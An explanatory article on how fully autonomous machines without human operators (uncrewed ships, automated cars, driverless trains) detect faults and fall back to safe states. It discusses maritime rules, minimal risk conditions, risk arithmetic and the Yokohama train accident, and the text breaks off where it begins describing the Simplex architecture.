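# Safety of fully autonomous systems without human operators: self-repair, maintenance and fallback to a safe state

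## What human operators do for safety and what their absence changes

For safety purposes, a fully autonomous system is a machine that runs with no person at hand to supervise, repair or switch it off. Common examples are driverless cars, crewless ships, spacecraft and unattended process plants. Their safety depends heavily on what happens after something breaks, because people have always dealt with that on most machines.

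Many ship engine rooms are unattended for part of the day. Regulators have worked on the consequences since at least 1971, when the United Nations shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships*, mainly out of concern about fire and flooding. The rules that followed show in some detail which tasks the automation takes over and which stay with the crew.

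### One failed pump

A diesel cargo ship is crossing the open ocean at night, with the engineers asleep and the engine room empty. Seawater cools the engine. It enters through a strainer, a coarse filter that catches weed and debris, and one of two pumps pushes it through a cooler. The bearing of the running pump seizes. The automation detects the falling pressure, starts the standby pump and raises an alarm. So far, nobody has done anything. Automatic changeover to standby machines is an old technology that already appears among the international rules in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1984).

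With an engineer aboard, the alarm sounds in her cabin. If she does not respond within a set time, a wider alarm calls the other engineers. She goes below, isolates the failed pump and fits a new bearing, so the ship has two working pumps again by morning. She also checks the strainer, finds it half full of weed, which no alarm has reported, and switches the flow to a clean strainer.

With nobody aboard, the standby pump still starts, but no one responds to the alarm, and the ship continues on one pump. Some days later weed clogs the strainer, the engine overheats and the safety system shuts it down. In *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Roa, who manages the engineering of such systems for the US Navy, gives this failure as the reason to automate the cleaning or changing of strainers. He also lists resetting a controller after a shutdown and restarting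 the machinery among the jobs people still do on ships with unattended engine rooms. With no one to do them, the crewless ship drifts, even though every automatic device aboard worked as designed.

### Faults, failures and spare parts

Engineers distinguish between faults, failures and hazards. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail, a failure as the loss of the item's ability to perform its function, and a hazard as a situation that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. The worn bearing was a fault, the stopped pump was a failure, and the drifting ship was a hazard if a coast or another vessel lay downwind.

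Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, as with the two pumps. It protects well against independent failures but poorly against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant parts at once. The choked strainer is a common cause because it starves both pumps, so a third pump would not have helped.

Redundancy is also lost as components fail, unless somebody repairs them. Suppose, for illustration, that a pump fails on average once in 10,000 running hours, at a constant rate. The chance that it fails within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10,000). If the engineer repairs the first pump in eight hours, the ship depends on a single pump for that time, and the chance of losing it is about 0.08 per cent. If the nearest mechanic is twenty days away, the chance with the same hardware is about 4.7 per cent, nearly sixty times as high. Much of the reliability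 of a redundant design therefore depends on how quickly people repair it.

After a fault, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk, while a fail-operational system keeps its essential function running. The engine shutdown was fail-safe for the engine, but a ship without propulsion may be in more danger than one with a hot engine. The rules in the U.S. Coast Guard circular reflect this conflict. Propulsion should shut down automatically only where the alternative could be serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion, and even then a ship may have an override. The override depends on an officer who can see the ship's position relative to the coast and decide to sacrifice the engine.

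### What the engineer was supplying

The engineer in the example noticed something that nobody had asked her to look for. On a crewed ship, people on watch walk round the machinery and check it by eye and ear. Roa proposes replacing them with more sensors, cameras, and acoustic and vibration monitoring. These can catch slow changes better than a person can, such as a gradual rise in vibration before a bearing fails. But each instrument detects only symptoms that a designer anticipated, and the weed was a problem because nobody had put a differential-pressure gauge on that strainer.

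Resetting a system after a safety shutdown is mostly a matter of judgement. The shutdown holds until someone has reason to believe that the cause has gone, because restarting a starved engine can wreck it. To do this alone, a control system has to establish that the problem is over and that all the conditions for a start are met, which Roa expects to require sensors that ordinary ships do not carry. Human repair work is even harder to replace. Roa's two options for routine maintenance are to automate it fully or to fit equipment that needs none during the mission.

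People also test equipment that normally sits idle. A fire-suppression system or an emergency shutdown valve acts only in an emergency, so it can be broken for months without any visible sign. Periodic trial runs, called proof tests, reveal these hidden faults. DNV is a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and inspects against them. According to its notice to shipowners, *Unattended machinery spaces*, the yearly inspection cannot cover every sensor and alarm, and the inspector decides what to test partly from the crew's records of periodic tests. Without a crew, the inspector loses those records too, unless the machinery can test itself and log the results.

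On ships where one generator normally carries the load, the crew test for blackouts by shutting it down on purpose to see whether the standby set takes over. DNV's *Testing of standby generators without class attendance* reports that restarting the machinery after a blackout is often problematic because of wrong settings, faulty backup power units or flat batteries inside the control electronics, which only a test reveals. It also lists the crew's unfamiliarity with the system as a cause. Crews therefore contribute to these problems as well as helping to fix them, and removing them removes some errors.

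In an emergency, the crew start the procedures. When fire breaks out, they release the extinguishing system, stop the fuel pumps and ventilation fans, and close the dampers and doors around the space. Aviation also depends on people for this. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* that a hand-operated extinguisher is no use on an aircraft with nobody aboard, so the function has to move to onboard sensors and systems.

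Finally, people improvise, and the older rules allow for this. The crew must be able to run essential machinery from beside it even if the automatic or remote control has failed. Where an engine starts automatically on compressed air, the 1984 circular limits consecutive failed attempts so that enough air remains for someone to start it locally, but a crewless ship has nobody on board to do so. Roa tells designers to anticipate "every conceivable function normally performed by humans". This is sound advice for the functions on his list, but designers cannot follow it completely because people also improvise when something happens that nobody anticipated.

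### Three degrees of absence

"Unmanned" covers very different situations. In the mildest, nobody is at the machine, but remote operators can monitor, advise or control it over a communication link. They could have seen the low-pressure alarm, slowed the ship and reset the engine by command, but they could not have cleaned the strainer by hand.

In a more severe case, the remote operators are reachable only some of the time, because satellite coverage has gaps, one operator looks after several machines, or the connection fails (a lost link). The machine must then manage on its own until an operator is available again, and still be in a recoverable condition.

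In extreme cases, nobody can intervene in time because the system is too far away or moves too fast. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second, so even with a perfect link and an attentive operator, it travels 300 metres if the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene and respond.

The test behind all of this is a comparison of times. A person counts as a safeguard against a given fault only if

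*t*(notice) + *t*(link) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm),

where the last term is the time from the fault to the harm. The degree of absence therefore belongs to the fault as much as to the machine. A ship that loses its engine 20 nautical miles off a lee shore and drifts at 2 knots has ten hours, which is ample for a remote operator and perhaps for a tug. The same ship in a narrow channel may have a minute.

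| What people supply | Remote operators available | Remote operators sometimes reachable | Nobody in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the unexpected | Only through cameras and sensors | After the link returns | Only what designers foresaw |
| Resetting and restarting | By remote command | Automatic, or after a wait | Automatic |
| Repairing | Needs a visit or a robot | Needs a visit or a robot | Spare equipment carries the function |
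| Testing idle equipment | By remote command, with instruments to confirm the result | In scheduled contact periods | Self-test, or a test before departure |
| Starting emergency procedures | Remote, with automatic backup | Automatic | Automatic |
| Improvising | Within the commands the link offers | Late, if at all | None |

### How far current rules assume people

Regulators have used this comparison of times for decades to decide when an engineer must be present. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *operating arrangements on Norwegian ships* (1992) treat an unattended engine room as an exception to continuous staffing. On passenger ships, the unattended period should normally not exceed two hours. On other ships, no more than 24 hours may pass between inspections. If the engines deliver more than 750 kilowatts, someone must be in the engine room during manoeuvres in and out of port, near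 offshore petroleum installations, in heavy traffic and in poor visibility, all situations where the time to harm is short.

Roa finds that the US Coast Guard's regulations and the classification societies' rules for unattended engine rooms are based on the same assumption of up to 24 hours unattended. This limit affects the hardware. The international rules of 1984 require the wells that collect leakage at the bottom of the engine room to be large enough for normal drainage "during the unattended period", and the controls for valves open to the sea to be placed so that a person has time to reach them as the space floods.

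The US regulation, as published by FindLaw, emphasizes systems that act automatically "until the crew can take action". If the power fails, the plant must restore it within 30 seconds. If nobody acknowledges an alarm in the time an engineer needs to reach the control position, a further alarm calls for assistance. Before leaving the plant, the engineers must complete and log a checklist confirming that the day's maintenance is done and that fire and flooding hazards are minimized. The automation covers the time between two visits, and these provisions do not require it to cope if the engineers never return.

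The main international text for ships with no crew is the MASS Code, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026. Its preamble acknowledges that earlier IMO rules assume at least a minimum crew aboard. Under the code, a human master should still be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and "should have the means to intervene when necessary". The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. The code states that operation without any human interaction has limitations, so remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over the autonomous functions. Qualified people should also be available, aboard or remotely, to diagnose and correct faults.

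This fits a ship whose operators are available. It also makes some provision for a lost link, since the ship should enter a predefined fallback state when necessary and its machinery should tolerate the loss of connection. A ship that nobody could reach for weeks seems unlikely to satisfy it. Even for ships in constant contact, naming a master does not ensure that the master can do the job. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, describes the danger as a "capability gap", in which someone holds the responsibility without the information, time, authority or means of intervention to fulfil it. The master of the drifting ship would be in that position if the only remedy was to clean a strainer 2,000 kilometres away.

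The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, so it does not apply to the vessels that come closest to real isolation, which are naval craft meant to run for 30 days or more without anyone aboard.

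Specialists disagree about how many new rules uncrewed vehicles need. Cook and colleagues, most of whom work for aircraft developers, hold that the existing US design rules for small aeroplanes are sufficient for uncrewed aircraft, even though regulators wrote them for aircraft with a pilot aboard. They argue that each rule addresses a hazard that stays the same wherever the pilot sits, so a designer can meet the rule's purpose by other means. Roa surveyed the guidance for autonomous ships and concluded that it falls short on the functions a long unattended mission needs, including automatic maintenance and recovery from breakdowns. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Cook and colleagues consider the design of aircraft that still have remote supervision. Of the rules they examined that mention a pilot or flight crew, about 41 per cent deal with passing information to and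 from people, and moving a display to the ground is comparatively easy. Only about 9 per cent deal with handling emergencies on board. The machinery on Roa's ships has to keep running for a month, and knowing a rule's purpose is little help until someone has worked out what will do the engineer's job.

Without human operators, designers have to settle beforehand each step the machine will take when something fails. The machine has to detect the fault and fall back to a simpler way of running or to a safe state. If the fault causes a fire or a flood, protective equipment has to start by itself. The machine then has to stay in its safe state until help arrives, repair whatever it can, and return to service only once the cause has gone. Someone also has to verify each of these steps before the machine leaves and again as it ages, because a standby pump that has never had to start can be broken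 without showing any sign of it.

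## Choosing a safe state

If nobody will be present when a machine develops a fault, its designers have to choose a safe state in advance. Stopping is the natural first choice, and it is usually right for a lathe or an escalator. For other machines, the choice depends on how much danger would remain after stopping, both from the machine itself and from its surroundings.

### Five machines that stop

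Stopping is a nearly ideal safe state for a train. The brakes apply automatically when the brake pipe loses pressure, the rails hold the train in place, and the signalling keeps other trains out of the stretch of track it occupies. It can usually stand there for hours with no consequence worse than delay to passengers. Whether stopping is safe still depends on location, however. A burning train should normally keep going until it is out of a tunnel, because the tunnel traps smoke and makes it hard for people to get out.

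A car that stops in a motorway lane also has reliable brakes, but no signalling system clears the lane behind it. At 108 km/h, a driver who notices the stationary car from 100 metres away has just over three seconds to brake or swerve. For as long as the car stays there, safety depends on how other drivers react.

A ship with its engine stopped can barely steer, because hardly any water flows past its rudder, but it still drifts with the current. A 2-knot current carries it over the seabed at about a metre per second. To stay in one place, the ship has to anchor, which requires fairly shallow water and a bottom that will hold the anchor, or run thrusters, which require power. In mid-ocean, though, it may drift for days without coming near anything.

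An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed. If its only engine fails at a height of 1,000 metres and it glides 12 metres forward for every metre it loses, it can reach the ground anywhere within about 12 kilometres in still air. Its safe state has to be a landing place within that distance, so the planner has to choose a route that keeps such a place within reach throughout the flight. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until the battery runs down.

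Control rods stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 per cent of full power and falls to about 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

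For an unattended machine, it matters whether the chosen state lasts without help. The stopped train needs nothing, while the hovering drone needs battery charge and the reactor needs cooling long after shutdown. A state that consumes something is safe only until the supply runs out, so designers have to compare how long the supply will last with the longest time that help might take to arrive.

### Safe for which system, and after which fault

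Car engineers have used "safe state" and "fail-safe" in several incompatible ways. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the definitions and proposes defining a safe state as one without unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. This definition depends on a threshold for unreasonable risk, and a state whose risk exceeds it is unsafe even if the machine has worked as designed.

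They then give each combination of faults *f* a value *o*(*f*):

- 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function,
- 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped performing its function,
- −1 if it is not in a safe state.

A fail-safe response, in which the system stops operating, has the value 0. A fail-operational response, in which it keeps operating, has the value 1. So does what Stolte and colleagues call a fail-degraded response, in which the system continues with reduced performance. A train can stop safely after almost any fault, but an aeroplane in flight has to keep flying, even if with reduced performance, until it has landed.

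A machine can be called fail-safe only for particular combinations of faults. A single combination that the designers failed to cover invalidates the claim that the entire system is fail-safe, and Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing all the combinations is "challenging to say the least". They cite a similar restriction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which treats a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation.

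Whether a state is safe also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Their example is a car whose steering has no mechanical link to the driver and relies on two electric motors. If one motor fails, it stops applying torque, which is a safe state for the motor, but the car is safe only if the other motor is strong enough to steer alone. The cargo ship's engine shutdown raised the same problem. Similarly, when a control computer detects an error and switches itself off, this does not ensure that the vehicle it was controlling is safe.

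### Fallback states at sea

The MASS Code, the IMO code for autonomous ships, distinguishes four conditions that depend on the ship's operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can do and within what limits. Individual systems on board have their own, narrower operating domains. The right-hand column of this table applies the four conditions to the ship with the seized cooling pump.

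| Condition | Meaning under the code | The ship with the seized pump |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship operates within its envelope | Both pumps work |
| Degraded state | Something deviates from normal and could lead to a fallback state, but the ship as a whole stays within its envelope | The standby pump carries the load |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and has entered a predefined state | The engine has stopped and the ship lies at anchor |
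| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state, or has exceeded its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident | The engine has stopped and the ship drifts towards a coast in water too deep for anchoring |

A degraded state is therefore still a form of normal operation. One system can leave its own operating domain while the ship stays within its envelope, which should cover every degraded state that designers can reasonably foresee. For example, if they can show that the ship is safe at half speed on one pump, losing a pump need not trigger a fallback.

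Stricter rules apply once the ship leaves its envelope. Designers must define each fallback state in advance, along with the conditions and actions for entering and leaving it, and these must be testable. They must also assess the risk of each state and show that it prevents the ship's condition from getting worse. The harm to avoid includes harm to other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, whereas the car industry's main functional safety standard covers only injury to people. If the ship departs even from its fallback state, contingency plans should take over.

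Under the code, a ship may also need at least two fallback states that do not rely on each other, and it should be able to enter any of them throughout normal operation. The risk assessment determines whether one is enough. Suppose a ship can either anchor or hold its position with electric thrusters. It cannot anchor in 2,000 metres of water, and the thrusters do not work in a blackout, so a blackout in deep water leaves it with neither option. A ship designed with two fallback states may therefore have only one, or none, on parts of its route. To satisfy the rule, designers would have to check, for every stretch of the voyage, whether each fallback state has what it needs and whether a single failure could remove several at once.

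The earlier *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, recommended a weaker version of this rule. A ship should always be able to enter at least one predefined "minimum risk condition", and a system separate from the main navigation system should take it there, so that one failure cannot disable both. The recommendation came from a two-day workshop with industry experts and from fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) for three ship designs with small crews aboard. It rests on expert judgement about ships that did not yet exist. The study also lists the hazard that designers set the limits for entering the state wrongly, so that the alarm comes too late or never, which is more serious on a ship with no crew.

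The code also sets an upper limit, since being in a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk. But it defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, without giving a number. In practice, the national authority that approves the ship has to agree the criteria, using the safety of a conventional ship as the benchmark. The code's design chapter also uses "fallback state" for systems that continue at reduced performance, although by the code's own definitions that would often be a degraded state. A designer relying on that passage could count slow steaming as a fallback state even though the ship has not left its envelope.

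### The minimal risk condition on the road

For road vehicles, the standard term for a safe state is "minimal risk condition". It comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes J3016's definition of it as a "stable, stopped condition". A person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition is narrower than that of a fallback state at sea, because the vehicle must be stationary and the only harm considered is a crash. It requires the risk to be lower than it would otherwise be, but states no maximum.

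The minimal risk condition depends on the vehicle and the fault. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might stop where it is.

Several researchers object that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that it is only the least risky state for the situation. Stolte and colleagues note that its risk may exceed the accepted level, in which case it does not meet their threshold for a safe state. They also found that a draft of ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from the limits of a correctly working system, treated the two terms as equivalent, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804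 kept them apart.

SAE's definition sets no limit on how much risk a vehicle may pose in its minimal risk state. German law tries to set one by requiring that a vehicle be removed from the road immediately if its minimal risk state endangers road safety or the flow of traffic. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) criticizes this rule because every such state carries some residual risk. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit automated vehicles altogether. On this reading, German law allows no risk at all, so neither it nor SAE's definition gives designers a usable limit for a stopped car.

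A further problem is that a badly designed car can meet the definition more easily than a good one. In a commentary on J3016, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society separates the *attainable* minimal risk condition, the best state the automated system can actually reach, from the *expected* one, the best state that a fully working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. Three cases illustrate the difference:

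- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driving system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected.
- A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. Again, a stop in the lane is both.
- The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It may have to stop in the lane because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the automated system has failed.

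The argument is that without this distinction, the definition becomes circular. At SAE's level 4, the automated system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver, while at level 3 it may depend on one. If the condition is whatever state a given system can manage, then any system that can stop meets the level 4 requirement, and none is left at level 3. The proposal is that, as a minimum, the vehicle should stop outside an active lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Its main weakness, which the commentary acknowledges, is that someone has to decide which parts belong to the driving system and which to the rest of the vehicle, when a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

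This minimum addresses poor design but does not answer the first objection. The car with the broken driveshaft has reached its expected condition but may still be in serious danger. Judging whether that danger is acceptable requires estimating it.

### How often, how risky and for how long

In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (2021), Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because its systems can degrade in many different ways. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary of the proposal, whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

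The manoeuvre that brings a vehicle to a safe state carries its own risk. Brettin and colleagues report an earlier simulation by some of their team in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and the fallback was unsafe under their assumptions. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, considers the risk of the manoeuvre together with the risk from the surroundings and aims to minimise the total.

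A simple way to combine all this is

risk per hour of driving ≈ *n* × (*m* + *r* × *T*),

where *n* is the number of such manoeuvres per hour of driving, *m* the collision risk of the manoeuvre itself, *r* the collision risk per minute in the final position, and *T* the number of minutes until the vehicle is out of danger.

A car that develops a fault on a motorway may be able to either stop in its lane or limp to the shoulder. In this example, which uses invented figures, a car stopped in the lane has a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute, and braking is assumed to add no risk. Limping to the shoulder carries a one-off risk of 5 in 100,000, and the shoulder itself is safe. If help takes 30 minutes to arrive, stopping in the lane carries a total risk of 30 in 100,000, six times the risk of limping to the shoulder.

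If help takes two minutes, stopping in the lane becomes the safer option. Its risk is then 2 in 100,000, less than half the risk of limping to the shoulder. The two risks are equal at five minutes, or at about five and a half if waiting on the shoulder adds a risk of, say, 1 in a million per minute. A lane stop might therefore be justified when a remote operator can clear the fault at once, even though it would be a poor choice for a car waiting for a tow truck.

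The car has to choose between stopping in the lane and limping before the length of the wait is known, and the typical wait is a poor guide. Suppose a remote reset works in two minutes nine times out of ten, and otherwise the car waits an hour for a truck. The average wait is then 7.8 minutes, and the average risk of stopping in the lane is 7.8 in 100,000. Limping is the better policy, even though stopping would be better in nine cases out of ten, so designers who test only the usual case would wrongly choose stopping.

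The result also depends on how well the car can still drive. After the deer strike, the risk of crossing to the shoulder without being able to detect traffic might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 5 in 100,000. Stopping in the lane is then safer for any wait shorter than 100 minutes. A fixed ranking that always puts the shoulder first would still send the car across the traffic, so the vehicle has to detect which functions it has lost before it selects a manoeuvre.

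Whether even the better option is safe enough depends on how often the cars have to stop. Suppose a fleet drives a total of 10,000 hours a day and each lane stop carries the 30-minute collision risk of 3 in 10,000. The operator can expect a collision about once every nine years if there is one lane stop per 10,000 hours, but roughly every 33 days if there is one per 100 hours. Assessing a single stop would not reveal this difference, because each stop is equally risky in both cases. The estimate of *r* is the weak point in these calculations, because the risk per minute changes with traffic, visibility and the shape of the road.

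### Stopped cars that block the road

These sums cover only collisions, as SAE's definition does, so they leave out cases such as a stationary car blocking an ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compiles public accounts of such cases from news reports, filings by San Francisco authorities and a California State Assembly hearing. It lists eleven entries dated 2022 to 2026, sorts them by whether the weakness lay in the vehicle's perception, planning or control, and suggests an improvement for each.

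In one incident recorded in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. This raises the separate problem of how an operator recovers a stranded fleet. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes that delayed buses and trams. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over, as a minimal risk manoeuvre requires, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a car in Austin stopped in the road near a mass shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way there.

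Designers could anticipate some of this, since ramps and fire stations are on the map and a planner can exclude them as stopping places. An active emergency scene isn't on the map, so the car has to recognize it or take instructions from the people in charge. Tandon and colleagues recommend vehicles that understand gestures and spoken commands from police and firefighters. The fallback would then depend again on people, in this case those who happen to be at the scene.

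The collection is good evidence that a stop can satisfy the road definition and still endanger others, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Five of the eleven entries come from the same hearing. Several do not concern a fallback stop. One car was driving at night without headlights, another drove away from police officers, and the vehicle that blocked a fire engine in 2025 was a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues do not explain how they selected the cases, and give no figures for distance driven or for stops that caused no trouble. They call the sample small and incomplete but say they aim for a representative one, which this method cannot ensure.

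According to the paper's text, a sudden stop left a pedestrian pinned under a tyre, but the table describes what appears to be the same accident as a pedestrian dragged under the vehicle. If the car dragged her, it was moving, and staying still would have been safer.

The study also does not compare the stops with what would have happened if the cars had kept driving despite the fault or uncertainty that made them stop. Collisions prevented by a stop leave no record, while everyone stuck behind a stopped car notices the blocked lane and is annoyed by it. Tandon and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to inconsistent reporting, since companies and public bodies record incidents in separate systems. Outsiders can therefore seldom work out how often these vehicles stop or how long they block traffic, and they need both figures to check whether a stopping policy is acceptable.

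## Detecting a fault and switching to a fallback control mode

Whatever its safe state is, the machine has to detect in time that it should go there. It also needs a fallback control mode to get there, which is a simpler or more restricted way of controlling the machine when the normal controller cannot be trusted.

### How machines detect faults

A self-test gives a component a task with a known result. For example, a computer writes patterns into its memory and reads them back, or a brake controller applies pressure before departure and checks whether it rises. Self-tests are most useful for backup components, which may otherwise sit idle for months, but they do not detect faults that develop between tests.

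A watchdog timer detects when the main program has crashed or got stuck. It is a countdown on separate hardware that the program must reset in every cycle. If the resets stop, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the computer or switches control to another one. Kodiak Robotics, which makes self-driving trucks, applies a similar idea to the whole driving system. According to the trade magazine Parcel and Postal Technology International, a separate safety computer pulls the truck over if it loses its connection to the main computer, even if the cause is only a loose cable. A simple watchdog does not detect wrong results, because a program that calculates the wrong steering angle can still reset the timer on schedule.

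Designers catch wrong results by comparing redundant channels. Two sensors or computers produce values for the same quantity, and a comparator raises an alarm if the values differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. The comparator cannot determine which of the two channels is wrong, so the machine usually has to switch to a fallback mode. Adding a third channel allows the machine to reject the value that disagrees with the other two and keep operating. These comparisons work only if the channels are independent, since channels running identical software make the same mistakes.

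The machine also has to check that it is still inside its operating domain, because fog or missing lane markings can leave a car unable to drive safely even when nothing in it has failed. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and sorted them into driving failures inside the domain, reaching the domain's limits, and events the designers did not consider, such as unforeseen combinations. Nobody can write a dedicated check for events in the last group, so the machine can detect them only through side effects, such as a wheel turning faster than the car is moving. No set of checks catches everything, and a redundant part helps only if the machine detects that it needs to use that part.

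### How fast detection has to be

Each fault leaves a certain amount of time before it can cause harm, which car engineers call the fault-tolerant time interval. Detection and reaction have to fit within it:

*t*(detect) + *t*(react) ≤ *t*(tolerate).

The same comparison decides whether a remote operator counts as a safeguard, except that here electronics react instead of a person. The reaction time lasts until the danger is over, which can be much longer than it takes to send a command.

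Suppose the forward sensors fail on a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If it takes half a second to detect this and start braking, it covers 15 metres. Braking at 3 m/s² then takes ten seconds and another 30² / (2 × 3) = 150 metres. The vehicle therefore needs 165 metres of clear road from the moment the sensors fail. If the sensors had detected 200 metres of clear road just before failing, the margin is 35 metres, enough for a little over one second of further delay. Braking twice as hard would save 75 metres, whereas faster detection could save at most 15, but it would increase the risk of a collision from behind.

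A steering fault leaves less time. If the vehicle veers off course by 2 degrees at the same speed, it moves sideways at about 1 m/s. With 90 centimetres to the edge of the lane, it crosses the line in less than 0.9 seconds. If detection takes half a second, less than 0.4 seconds remain. A ten-second stop would take too long, so a second steering motor has to take over. A function has to be fail-operational when a fault in it leaves less time than the machine needs to stop.

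Faster detection tends to produce more false alarms. Kodiak's truck system checks more than 1,000 components and processes ten times a second, or at least 36 million checks an hour. If one check in a million gave a false reading, the truck would have a false alarm every 100 seconds. Requiring three bad readings in a row would eliminate nearly all of these if the errors were independent, and would delay detection by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at 30 m/s. But the errors are often not independent. For example, a low sun can blind a camera for several seconds. Unnecessary fallbacks also bring risk and inconvenience, which gives designers a reason to relax their checks, as happened on a driverless railway in Yokohama, where designers removed a check that would have prevented an accident.

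### The Yokohama train

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at about 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) attributes the crash to a broken wire and several checks that failed to respond.

Two wires carried the direction command to the motor controllers. One was live for outbound travel and the other for inbound. The outbound wire had been rubbing against a steel rail in an equipment compartment since the train was built, and vibration wore through its insulation. It broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident. The motor controllers stored the previous direction and kept using it if both wires were dead, so the train continued outbound. It then came back inbound using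 the intact wire. When it had to change direction again at Shin-Sugita, the outbound wire stayed dead and the controllers wrongly kept the stored inbound direction.

The circuit breaker could have revealed the fault when the wire broke. About 65 amperes flowed through the breaker, which was rated at 15, but only for 0.27 seconds, too short to trip it. The Board considers it highly likely that a separate 5-ampere breaker for the direction circuit would have tripped and triggered the emergency brake.

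Before departure, equipment at the station also checked that the train had set the commanded direction. But the train's reply came from a different wire, which selected the driving desk at the front. That wire worked, so the reply was "outbound" and matched the command. The reply originally came from the direction wires. The operator and the vehicle manufacturer changed this because a train that overshoots the platform has to reverse slowly, and its direction wires then don't match the station's command. The change prevented these false mismatches but removed the comparison that would have exposed the broken wire.

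The train also had a reverse-running detector. It applied the emergency brake only if a direction wire was live, the speed was between 3 and 20 km/h, and the train had moved the wrong way for more than a second. The manufacturer had designed it for trains that roll backwards when starting uphill and assumed that the direction signal would be correct, so the broken wire disabled it. If the train accelerated steadily, it reached 3 km/h about a second after starting. A detector that did not depend on this signal would have acted a second later, when the train had covered less than 2 of the 24.5 metres to the buffer stop. Faster electronics would not have helped, because there was already plenty of time to detect the fault.

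The last protection was a stretch of track at the end of the line where the train was meant to brake automatically if it entered too fast. The active antenna was in the car at the far end of the train and reached this stretch only after the train had pushed the buffer stop 86 millimetres. The receiver also needed half a second to accept a new signal, during which a train at 25 km/h travels about 3.5 metres.

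Safer designs were already in use. On ordinary Japanese trains, the motors generally receive no power command unless a direction command is present, and the line's older trains had no direction memory, so a broken wire would have kept them from moving. Six other operators of driverless lines compared the direction information from the ground, the motor controllers and the train protection equipment, and kept the train stationary if the three did not match. The Japan Transport Safety Board also notes that on a crewed train, the crew would be expected to notice the train running in reverse and stop it.

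The operator, the manufacturer and its suppliers held 63 design meetings without examining what would happen if both direction wires were dead. The operator thought the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the entire design, while the manufacturer relied on each supplier for the safety of its own device. After the accident, the operator had the controllers changed so they drive the motors only when one of the two wires is live. The train now reports the state of those wires to the station and applies its emergency brake if it moves while both are dead.

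### The Simplex architecture

The checks so far look for particular symptoms of a fault. Run-time assurance works differently. It predicts whether the machine is about to enter a state from which a backup could no longer save it, whatever the reason. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, present it as a way to use a main controller that nobody can fully verify. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, each control cycle has four steps:

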